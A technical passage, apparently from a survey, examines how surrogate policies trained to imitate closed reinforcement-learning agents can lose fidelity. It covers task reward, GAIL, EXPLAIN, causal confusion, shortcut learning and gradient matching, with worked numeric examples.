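If a closed agent hides its action values, an analyst can't compute these targets and has to train on the agent's choices alone. On four Atari games, students trained on choices scored 78% to 148% of their teachers' scores, compared with 95% to 155% for students trained on the values. The highest relative scores in both groups came on Q*bert, from students that had never received a reward. An exact copy would score the same as the original on average, so a much higher score is a sign of poor fidelity even under pure imitation.

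The simplest way to add reward is to add a reinforcement-learning loss to the imitation loss, as *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does with the DQN loss and the KL divergence. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a cross-entropy term to a reinforcement-learning loss, with a weight that can change during training. Its stated aim is to give the student helpful guidance rather than make it converge to the teacher's policy. This is sensible for training a strong player, but it means that a kickstarted student is not meant to be a surrogate in the sense used here.

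*GoldenStart* (2026) combines terms for closeness to the teacher's actions, value, and entropy. The entropy term rewards the student for varying its choices. Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning because they encourage exploration, but they too make a surrogate less faithful to the agent. In the two-action state, an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no task reward lowers $p$ from 0.90 to about 0.71.

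Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, built a weighted sum on PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. In each round, the student acts in the environment and stores its experience, including rewards. It then trains on the stored data several times, maximising the average of

$$\min\!\big(\rho\hat A,\; g(\epsilon,\hat A)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta\big)\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon).$$

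Here $\rho$ is the student's current probability for a stored action, divided by its probability when the student took that action. $\hat A$ estimates how much better the action was than the student's average. The cap $g$ equals $(1+\epsilon)\hat A$ for good actions and $(1-\epsilon)\hat A$ for bad ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. The weight $\lambda$ applies to imitation, so a low $\lambda$ has the same effect as a high $\beta$. Spigler found that students with a lower $\lambda$ were better able to outperform their teachers.

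One of Spigler's experiments comes close to testing whether the method preserves an agent's mistakes. He damaged trained teachers by adding random noise to their weights, then trained larger students to imitate them. The table gives scores on four Atari games as a fraction of the undamaged teacher's score.

| Game | Damaged teacher | Student, imitation only | Student, imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
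| BeamRider | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Q*bert | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of student controlled the game during training while the teacher supplied the targets. Spigler reports average scores of 0.34 for the damaged teachers and 0.64 for students with reward in the main results, and 0.42 and 0.69 in an appendix. In both cases, the students recovered much of the performance lost to the damage. Spigler presents this as robustness to imperfect teachers, but it is a failure if the student is meant to explain the damaged teacher, because the student no longer plays like it. Spigler did not measure how often the students chose their teachers' actions, so we can tell from the scores that behaviour changed, but not in which situations.

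Adding task reward to the imitation objective can also prevent convergence. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training with this combined objective can cycle forever when the student controls data collection. In their example, the student uses the same parameter in two states that the teacher can tell apart, and the imitation loss applies in only one of them. The parameter influences how often the student visits that state, which determines how strongly the imitation loss affects the parameter. The update ignores the parameter's influence on visits, and the policy oscillates. Gradient-based explanations of such a surrogate would depend on when training stopped. Czarnecki and colleagues restore convergence by adding a reward equal to minus the disagreement between student and teacher at the next step. They also note that researchers often hide the problem by lowering the learning rate or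 stopping early.

### Cloning first and reinforcement learning afterwards

An analyst can clone the agent and then continue training on task reward, instead of mixing the imitation and reward signals. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose reinforcement learning network started from a network trained on expert moves.

In the two-action state, cloning gives $p = 0.9$. The average reward is $1-p$, so each gradient step on it changes the log-odds of going left by $-p(1-p)$ times the step size. With a step size of 1, the first step lowers the log-odds by only 0.09, but later steps are larger. The fourteenth takes $p$ below one half, and $p$ then keeps falling towards zero. The objective has no term that keeps the policy close to the agent's, so how closely the final policy matches the agent's depends on how soon training stops.

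Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, kept some imitation in the later phase. Their method, DQfD, trains a network to estimate action values $Q$, and its imitation loss is

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network values the demonstrator's action at 2.0 and the alternative at 1.5, the loss is $2.3 - 2.0 = 0.3$, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.8. The full objective adds this to three other losses:

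$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

$J_{DQ}$ compares the network's value estimates with the reward that follows over one step, $J_n$ does the same over ten steps, and $J_{L2}$ penalizes large weights. The network first trains for 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone, then starts to play and learns from a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience. The imitation loss applies only to the demonstrations. A surrogate trained this way learns from reward in states the demonstrator never visited, and has no direct evidence of what the agent would do there.

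Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with demonstrations from a human who played each game three to twelve times. DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in every game. On Road Runner, trained agents usually learn to exploit the scoring and end up playing very differently from people. DQfD started from human demonstrations that scored at most 20,200 and went on to beat that score. An explanation of the resulting policy might well describe a trick the human never used.

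*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) to copy closed agents from recorded play, but did not report how often the copies chose the same actions as the agents.

### Whether task reward helps an explainer

The best argument for adding task reward is that it helps with drift. Suppose a surrogate trained on recordings of the Go2 leans further than the robot ever did. The recordings contain no action to imitate at that angle, but a reward for staying upright can still teach the surrogate to recover. It then returns to states the agent visited, where it imitates better, and its trajectories may match the agent's for longer.

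However, the surrogate did not learn this recovery from the agent, so its gradients at that angle show how one solution to the balance problem works and give no evidence about the agent's solution. If the analyst can query the agent, DAgger provides the agent's own recovery, so the argument for adding reward is strongest when only recordings exist. Even then, reward may not be necessary. On four simulated robots, Spigler's students reached about the same score as their teachers with or without reward, although these students could query their teachers.

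Another argument is that some states matter more than others, and a small surrogate can't match the agent everywhere. For example, there might be 100 equally common states, where the wrong action lowers reward by 0.01 in 90 of them and by 1 in the other 10. If a linear surrogate can match the agent in only one of these groups, plain cloning produces one that matches it in the 90 and loses 10 points of reward in the other 10. With enough task reward added to the objective, the surrogate matches the agent in the 10 instead and loses only 0.9. This is a good trade for someone who wants to know what makes the agent succeed, but action fidelity falls from 90% to 10%. The analyst should report the lower fidelity, because a reader could easily take the surrogate for a general account of the agent.

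Spigler's results on small students give this argument some support. On four games with randomly generated levels, students with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters averaged 93% of its score with reward and 78% without. In robot tests, reward raised a small student's score from 93% to 98% of the teacher's for a simulated humanoid, but lowered it from 98% to 92% for a four-legged robot. The method with reward also reuses each batch of data several times, which the others don't, so reward may not be the only cause of the gains.

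However, task reward corrects the mistakes an analyst may most want to explain, since people often ask for an explanation after something has gone wrong. If a delivery robot keeps clipping the same kerb, its recordings show what it does there, and a faithful surrogate should clip the kerb too. A penalty for collisions would teach the surrogate to avoid the kerb, and its gradients would then show how to use the camera to detect a kerb, which the robot failed to do.

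The analyst must also guess which reward to use. Hester and colleagues found that earlier DQN agents did badly at the game Private Eye because their training capped every reward at 1, so an action worth 25,000 points counted no more than one worth 10. Hester and colleagues instead trained their agent on the logarithm of one plus the score, which gives these actions rewards of 10.1 and 2.4. The two versions of the reward favour different behaviour in the same game. A closed robot's developer may have trained it on an undisclosed mixture of terms for speed, smoothness and energy use. If the analyst's reward differs from that mixture, training moves the surrogate towards goals the agent may never have had.

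If a surrogate can't learn to walk without task reward, the analyst can include the reward early in training and reduce $\beta$ to zero before training ends. In the two-action state, this brings $p$ back to 0.9. With a large network, removing the reward isn't guaranteed to undo its effect, so the analyst should check action fidelity separately on episodes in which the agent failed.

### Rewarding resemblance alone

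An imitation reward can deal with drift without favouring success. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains the surrogate against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator sees observation-action pairs and outputs $D(s,a)$, its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the surrogate. The objective is

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\ln D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\ln(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\hat\pi),$$

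where $H$ is an optional entropy bonus. Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator learns to tell new surrogate data from the agent's recordings, and the surrogate then takes a reinforcement-learning step with $-\ln D(s,a)$ as its reward. This requires an environment in which to run the surrogate, but it doesn't require any queries to the agent.

In the two-action state, suppose the surrogate goes left with probability $p = 0.6$. The best possible discriminator outputs $0.6/(0.6+0.9) = 0.4$ for left and $0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$ for right. The rewards are 0.92 for left and 0.22 for right, which pushes the surrogate to go left more often. When $p$ reaches 0.9, both rewards equal 0.69, so the surrogate gains nothing by changing further. The surrogate learns to make the agent's mistake as often as the agent does, because the task reward never enters the calculation.

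The discriminator scores observations as well as actions, so a surrogate that drifts into unfamiliar states receives less reward and learns to avoid them. Adversarial methods of this kind can't learn from task reward, which makes them suitable for explaining an agent, although Hester and colleagues see it as a limitation. xGAIL, which explains the decisions of recorded drivers, starts from a policy trained with such a method.

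An imitation reward avoids the problem only if the surrogate gets the most reward by matching the agent, mistakes included. This depends partly on the recordings. If the analyst has removed the agent's failures from them, the discriminator will learn to associate failure with the surrogate, and the imitation reward will penalise failure much as a task reward would.

The result also depends on the reward formula. Czarnecki and colleagues analyse a method that rewards the student with the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the student's action. In the two-action state, this gives $-0.11$ for left and $-2.30$ for right, so the surrogate gets the most reward by always going left. It learns $p = 1$ instead of 0.9 and loses the agent's occasional right turns. These rewards are also never positive, so a surrogate can sometimes score better by ending an episode early. GAIL's reward, $-\ln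 D$, is never negative, so it can favour longer episodes. If the Go2 sometimes falls over and a fall ends the episode, a surrogate that stays upright collects more reward, which may make it steadier than the robot it imitates.

### EXPLAIN and the agent's own advantages

EXPLAIN, the algorithm introduced in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, takes a different approach to the problem of limited capacity. It fits a readable surrogate, a softmax regression whose scores are linear in the inputs, and uses the agent's advantage function to decide where accuracy matters most. The advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ is

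$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*$ is the agent's expected return if it takes $a$ and then carries on as usual, and $V^*$ is its expected return from that state on average. On a quiet day in a financial market, buying and selling bring almost the same profit, so both advantages are near zero. Just before a large price change, one is strongly positive and the other strongly negative.

The method rests on a lower bound for how much return the surrogate gains or loses relative to the agent, adapted from earlier work by Pirotta and colleagues. Writing $\bar G$ for expected return and assuming rewards between 0 and 1,

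$$\bar G(\hat\pi) - \bar G(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{A}(\hat\pi) - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_\infty^2.$$

$\mathbb{A}(\hat\pi)$ is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in states the agent visits. The other term penalises the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured by adding up the differences in action probabilities. (An earlier line in the paper lacks the square, but the difference enters the derivation twice.)

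The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the squared difference is 495,000, while no policy can earn a return above 100. The bound is therefore useful only if the difference is below about 0.014 in every state. With two actions, the surrogate's probabilities must be within 0.7 percentage points of the agent's. A linear surrogate of a neural network will rarely come that close.

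EXPLAIN keeps the two terms but replaces the large factor with an adjustable weight $\eta$, and the largest difference with a sum of squared differences, $L$. The gradients are

$$\nabla\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^*(s,a)\big],$$

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\big[2\,\nabla\ln\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi^*(a\mid s)\big)\big],$$

with states drawn from the agent's recordings and actions from the surrogate. Each update adds a small multiple of $\nabla\mathbb{A} - \eta\nabla L$ to the weights. The first gradient makes actions with a high advantage more likely, while the second moves every probability towards the agent's, whether or not the state matters. The analyst collects the data once and needs no further queries.

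Using advantages can bring back the problem with task reward. In the two-action state, the agent's average reward is 0.1, so the advantages are $-0.1$ for left and $0.9$ for right. If the surrogate goes left with probability $p$, its average advantage is $0.9 - p$, which is the task reward minus a constant. The best $p$ is $0.9 - 1/(4\eta)$, or 0.65 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.40 at $\eta = 0.5$. When $\eta$ is below about 0.28, the surrogate never goes left. The experiments used much smaller weights, 0.01 on one control task and 0.001 on another.

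The conflict doesn't arise for the agents in those experiments, because their advantages come from their own value estimates. A DQN agent takes the action it values most, so that action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one. The advantage term therefore can't favour an action the agent wouldn't take, even if the agent's value estimates are wrong. It affects only which mismatches count most, so it suits an explainer better than task reward does.

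A closed agent, however, doesn't supply the numbers EXPLAIN needs, which are the value of every available action at each recorded step and the agent's action probabilities. An outsider with a simulator could estimate the values by forcing each action in turn and letting the agent carry on from there. For 1,000 states and 100 actions, that takes 100,000 simulated runs, even with one run per action. The estimates would also measure what actually follows from each action, not what the agent expects, so using them would favour correcting the agent's mistakes, as in the two-action state.

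*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* compares EXPLAIN with behaviour cloning on two control tasks, each repeated with six random seeds. The first task is to balance a pole on a cart by choosing among 100 actions, which are passed through a sine function so that several push the cart equally hard. Cloning penalises a surrogate for choosing an equivalent action with a different label, but the advantage term is the same for both actions. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded trajectories, cloning alone came close to the agent's return, and adding the advantage term gave a higher average and less variation. In the second task, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and cloning alone was good enough. Small errors do little harm there, whereas on the pole task they quickly add up to failure.

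The paper also applies EXPLAIN to an agent that trades a financial instrument by buying, short-selling or doing nothing. The agent consists of tree-based models that predict the profit from each action, and their importance scores indicate that most of the inputs matter. The linear surrogate learned a much simpler rule: buy if buyers' volume at the best price exceeds sellers' volume, and short-sell if it is smaller. The paper describes the surrogate's profits as satisfactory compared with the agent's, in a simulation without transaction costs.

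This trading rule is clear and plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains the agent. The paper claims that EXPLAIN can outperform cloning in complex tasks such as trading, yet its trading experiment compares the surrogate only with the agent. The comparisons all measure return or profit, not how often the surrogate and the agent chose the same action. The agent may rely mainly on the balance between buyers and sellers, or it may also use many other inputs in ways that a linear rule can't express and that make little difference to profit. Examining cases where the agent and the rule choose differently would help to settle which is true.

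## Whether matching actions also matches gradients

A surrogate can match the agent's actions almost perfectly and still have the wrong gradients. Its output may oscillate rapidly but only slightly around the agent's, or it may rely on an input that is only correlated with the one the agent uses. Both failures are easy to prove, and they need different remedies.

### Close outputs with very different slopes

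Suppose the agent's action equals its single sensor reading, $f(x) = x$, and the surrogate computes

$$g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The two actions never differ by more than 0.01. If the readings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the surrogate reproduces over 99.98% of the variation in the agent's actions. The agent's slope is 1 everywhere, but the surrogate's is

$$g'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x),$$

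which runs from −9 to 11. For about 47% of readings it is negative, so almost half the time the surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign. A closer match in actions need not help. With $0.001\sin(100{,}000x)$ as the extra term, the largest action error is ten times smaller and the largest slope error ten times bigger.

This failure is easier to detect with small interventions than with large ones. Raising the reading by 0.1 changes the agent's action by 0.1 and the surrogate's by between 0.08 and 0.12. Raising it from 0 to 0.001 changes the agent's action by 0.001 and the surrogate's by 0.0094. Integrated gradients also smooth out the oscillation by averaging the slope along a path. From 0 to 1, the exact attribution is 1.008 for the surrogate and 1 for the agent. However, estimating the surrogate's attribution from the slope at 50 evenly spaced midpoints gives about 0.85, because the samples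 are further apart than the oscillations.

### Two sensors that always agree

The trotting robot's knee readings were a mild case of the other failure. In the extreme case, two sensors $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal values in every recorded observation, the agent outputs $x_1$, and the surrogate outputs $x_2$. The surrogate's actions on these observations are all correct, but its gradient is (0, 1) and the agent's is (1, 0). Integrated gradients don't help, since they also attribute the whole action to the wrong sensor. Any surrogate of the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ fits the recorded data perfectly as long as $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, including one with weights of 5 and −4.

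As with the knee readings, the analyst can distinguish the agent from the surrogate by changing one sensor reading while holding the other fixed. Raising $x_1$ alone changes only the agent's action. Raising both readings by the same amount changes both actions equally, so it can't distinguish the two. If both sensors measure tilt, tilting the robot changes both readings together, so the analyst has to feed the controller an altered reading.

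The same thing can happen with objects in a camera image. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl's and still grasp the cup correctly every time in training. Moving the bowl but not the cup would reveal the mistake.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

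Sometimes the agent's own actions cause the misleading input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing triggers it to start.

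De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In the games, this action appeared as a symbol on the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn as much reward as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse despite having a lower validation loss.

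The paper also reports a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that showed the same pattern without a planted clue. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). But it averaged more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train a single network to handle all $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ inputs. The network receives a random mask $G$ and the inputs that $G$ leaves visible. They then find the right mask in one of two ways. With expert queries, they run the masked policies to collect states, ask the expert what to do where the policies disagree most, and favour masks whose policies predict the expert's answers. With policy execution, they run the policies and favour masks whose policies earn a high return. An image code with 30 numbers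 has over a billion possible masks, so they use a linear model to estimate the value of including each input separately.

Both approaches found the true causes in the two control tasks. Expert queries also led to higher rewards than DAgger, which needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do similarly well. On the Atari games, policy execution worked but expert queries did not. De Haan and colleagues think expert queries failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

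That reasoning applies to someone who wants a good player. An explainer wants the surrogate to agree with the agent, and policy execution has the same flaw as task reward. If the closed driving agent really brakes because of its dashboard light, selecting masks by return would make the surrogate ignore the light and hide the fault.

The method also needs each input to describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of a control task with a rotation, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera pixels are harder to handle, and for the games they first had to train a network to compress each image into a short code.

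If a surrogate has wrongly learned to brake because the brake light is on, running it should expose the mistake, since the light depends on the surrogate's own braking. Running it would not reveal that the surrogate relies on the wrong one of two tilt sensors, because the sensors agree whichever policy controls the robot. Research on causal confusion mostly looks for mistakes that harm performance, but explaining the agent also requires finding mistakes that don't.

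Later remedies need less access, though not all suit an explainer. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that repeat the previous action and needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to decide which observations to mask, without expert queries or reward. Its masking is conservative, so it should not hide inputs the expert uses, but it may leave some misleading inputs visible, and the surrogate's gradients could still mark those as important.

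*GABRIL* (2025) guides the policy's training with records of where people look. This makes sense for imitating a person, but if the surrogate is imitating a closed robot, it would push the surrogate towards the evidence a person would use, which may not be what the robot uses.

### Shortcuts in large robot policies

The same ambiguity arises in policies trained on large collections of robot data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the policy $\pi_0$ on two sets of real-world demonstrations. One paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot was given instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. A policy that follows the instruction and one that recognises the viewpoint would have acted identically in training, so only the new pairing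 could show which one the robot had learned.

They also derive how closely viewpoint and task go together in such data. For two equally large sets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, a measure of variety, of the tasks and viewpoints within each set. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and $\bar I = 1$. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, $C = 8$ bits and $\bar I = 1/3$.

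Xing, Luo and colleagues conclude that variety within each set weakens the shortcut. But in both cases the viewpoint still identifies with certainty which set a recording came from, and the formula's score falls only because there is more to know about the task. Overlap between the sets, which they also recommend, weakens the shortcut directly. An analyst recording a closed robot should therefore repeat the same task from different viewpoints and record different tasks from the same viewpoint.

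*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models in simulation by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object, then recording where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

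A model could produce this result by repeating the scene's usual movement or by going to where the named object used to be. To distinguish these, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the place for the scene's original task, while the other three mostly went to where the new object had been in training.

They also blocked the connections that carry the instruction directly to the action in $\pi_{0.5}$. When objects were moved, successful reaches rose from 29 to 64 out of 200 under a stricter count. With objects in their usual places, the model still reached them in 199 of 200 episodes. So a surrogate trained only on the usual scenes could lack that direct influence and still match the agent on almost every reach.

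### When the data fit several explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such problems as failures of identifiability. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-imaging analysis found apparently meaningful activity in a dead fish. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it. To apply this to explanations, the paper specifies a set of candidate explanations, a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the system, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of a candidate $e$ is

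$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big],$$

and the problem is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

In the two-sensor case, if the analyst asks only what the agent does on recorded observations, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero error. If the analyst also asks what happens when $x_1$ alone rises by 0.1, only the weights (1, 0) still have zero error. As long as some candidate matches the agent on every question, extra questions can only narrow the choice. Preferring simpler surrogates helps less, because a surrogate restricted to one sensor could still use either.

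The agent itself may also have redundant causes. The paper describes a system that copies its input to two internal parts and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A delivery robot that brakes when either its camera or its ultrasound sensor detects an obstacle would behave the same way. In front of an obstacle, the robot still brakes if one signal is switched off, so an analyst who only switches off single signals might conclude that neither matters. On a clear path, switching on either signal alone makes the robot brake, which shows that each is enough.

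*The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit when there isn't enough evidence to choose between them. It also recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks, because a network's saliency maps can look plausible even after its weights have been randomised. One such check for a surrogate is to train several copies of it on shuffled actions. If the copies' maps look like the real surrogate's, its map probably reflects the images or the architecture more than the agent.

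### Comparing surrogates from different seeds

Even without queries, an analyst can find out how much an explanation depends on chance by training several surrogates from different random seeds. In the two-sensor case, the readings are identical, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its initial value. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.6 end at 0.1 and 0.9. Both surrogates fit perfectly, but a different sensor matters more in each.

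In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed an optimal policy for a simulated task and trained neural networks on its state-action pairs, using different seeds. They then used a verification tool to find every state each network could reach and the probability of each transition. Some networks had identical reachable states and transition probabilities, but their gradients ranked the inputs differently.

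This is stronger evidence than similar test scores, because the check covered every state the policies could reach for the task. One limitation is that the inputs were whole numbers, so the gradients describe fractional changes that could never occur. This gave the networks more freedom to differ than they would have with continuous sensors.

When explanations differ between seeds, at least some of them are wrong, but explanations that match can also be wrong. Suppose sensor $x_2$ always reads ten times $x_1$, and the agent uses only $x_1$. Gradient descent from any seed with initial weights near zero ends at weights of about 0.01 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ accounts for 99% of the surrogate's output even though the agent ignores it.

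### Smoothness and broader data

The sine example looks contrived, and one can object that a sensible policy would not oscillate like that. This objection can be made precise. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between the two actions, and suppose the slope of the difference $f - g$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of $x$. Over a step of length $h$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$|f'(x) - g'(x)| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{h} + \frac{Kh}{2}.$$

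The right-hand side is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\epsilon/K}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\epsilon K}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1$, the slopes differ by at most 0.2. In the sine example, $K$ is 10,000 and the bound is 20, which allows the actual error of 10.

For smooth policies, close actions imply close slopes. But $K$ depends on the agent as well as the surrogate, and an outsider can't compute the agent's contribution. Many networks also use ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so they have no finite $K$. The argument also requires close actions throughout a neighbourhood, including at points where only one sensor changes. In the two-sensor case, the agent and surrogate are both smooth, but the recordings contain no such points.

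Broader data can supply those points. If the analyst adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each sensor, the surrogate that uses the wrong sensor has a mean squared error of 0.02 instead of zero. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the error is only 0.0002, which other fitting errors could easily hide. If the analyst has only recordings, the sensors may still disagree in episodes with glare, blocked cameras or sensor faults, so the analyst should keep those episodes.

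Adding noise may produce combinations of readings that the agent has never encountered, and its response to them may differ from its usual behaviour. Broader data also does not rule out the oscillating surrogate, which stays within 0.01 of the agent at every reading.

### Training on sensitivities as well as actions

A more direct reply is to make the surrogate match the agent's gradients as well. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, use the loss

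$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big) + \ell_1\big(\nabla g(x_i), \nabla f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ compares outputs and $\ell_1$ compares derivatives with respect to the inputs. With squared errors, the oscillating surrogate's output loss averages only 0.00005, but its derivative loss averages 50. The surrogate that uses the wrong sensor has an output loss of 0 and a derivative loss of 2.

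Czarnecki and colleagues used this loss to copy policies for three Atari games into smaller networks. On held-out episodes of Breakout and Space Invaders, the copies matched the original policies' action choices and probabilities much better than copies trained without it, especially when training data were scarce. The gain on Pong was small. These results measure how well the actions matched, not how well the gradients matched in new states.

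In a separate test, the method did worse than ordinary training on a rapidly oscillating function when there were few examples. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can fit any values and any gradients at a finite set of points, even if the gradients are unrelated to the function that produced the values. A perfect fit at the training points therefore doesn't guarantee that values or gradients match between them. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) studies how wide two-layer networks learn from values and directional derivatives, but the same limit applies even if such a network fits its training data perfectly.

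Computing exact derivatives requires the agent's weights. Czarnecki and colleagues note that finite differences can approximate the derivatives of a black box. Two queries are enough to estimate the derivative in one direction, so an analyst could test one random direction per camera image instead of perturbing each of its 150,528 values separately. In the two-sensor case, almost any direction would reveal that the surrogate relies on the wrong sensor.

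The agent's outputs must be precise, though. If it rounds its actions to the nearest 0.001, an input step of 0.01 can give a slope that is wrong by 0.1. If it reveals only a choice from a list, a small step rarely changes the choice, so the estimated slope is almost always zero. Recordings alone can't provide these derivatives.

### Penalising gradients on inputs the agent ignores

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, use a coarser guide than derivatives. Their method, DIGR, first blurs parts of the input and measures how much the original policy's action probabilities change. It then trains a surrogate with the loss

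$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M_i \le 0.1]\,\tilde S_i\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi_\theta)\big].$$

$M_i$ is the blurring score for input $i$, and $\tilde S_i$ is the surrogate's gradient saliency for that input. Both are scaled so that the largest value in each image is 1. The first term penalises gradients on inputs that barely affect the original. The second term keeps the surrogate's action probabilities close to the original's.

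DIGR needs the original agent's action probabilities for ordinary and blurred inputs, including those from states the surrogate reaches when it is in control, but not the agent's weights. In the two-sensor case, blurring $x_2$ alone would leave the agent's action unchanged, so DIGR would penalise the surrogate's gradient on $x_2$ and steer the surrogate towards $x_1$. DIGR could not distinguish between two neighbouring pixels covered by the same blur.

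Xing, Nagata and colleagues tested the maps on a grid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object. They assumed that the agent and the object were relevant and that empty tiles were not, then computed the AUC, which is the chance that a relevant pixel scores higher than an irrelevant one.

| Saliency map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original policy, plain gradient | 0.840 |
| Original policy, integrated gradients | 0.900 |
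| Original policy, blurring | 0.989 |
| DIGR surrogate, plain gradient | 0.997 |

The DIGR maps are also fast. In a driving simulator that produces an image every 0.05 seconds, a blurring map took 0.97 seconds to compute and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds. The surrogates performed about as well as the originals.

The AUC shows that the maps highlight sensible objects, but not that they describe the original policy. If the original policy responded to empty tiles, a map that showed this would score worse. The loss also specifies only where gradients should be small. For inputs above the threshold, the surrogate's gradients don't have to match the original's in size or sign.

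There is also direct evidence that a surrogate's gradients can differ from the original's. DIGR surrogates were much more robust than the original policies to adversarial attacks, which make small, deliberate changes to the input. This robustness is useful in a deployed policy, but it means the surrogates respond differently to small input changes, which is what gradients measure.

### What is lost by explaining a smoother model

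DIGR's clean maps are an example of a wider trade-off, which Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, analyse for image classifiers. Gradient maps of ReLU networks look grainy, and many methods clean them up by in effect explaining a smoother function $\tilde f$ in place of the network $f$. The paper calls the resulting loss the explanation gap:

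$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx \;\propto\; \int \omega^2\,\big|\hat f(\omega) - \hat{\tilde f}(\omega)\big|^2\,d\omega.$$

The second form splits each function into waves of frequency $\omega$ and multiplies the squared difference at each frequency by $\omega^2$. In the sine example, the mean squared difference in actions is 0.00005 and the frequency is 1,000, so the mean squared difference in slopes is $0.00005 \times 1000^2 = 50$.

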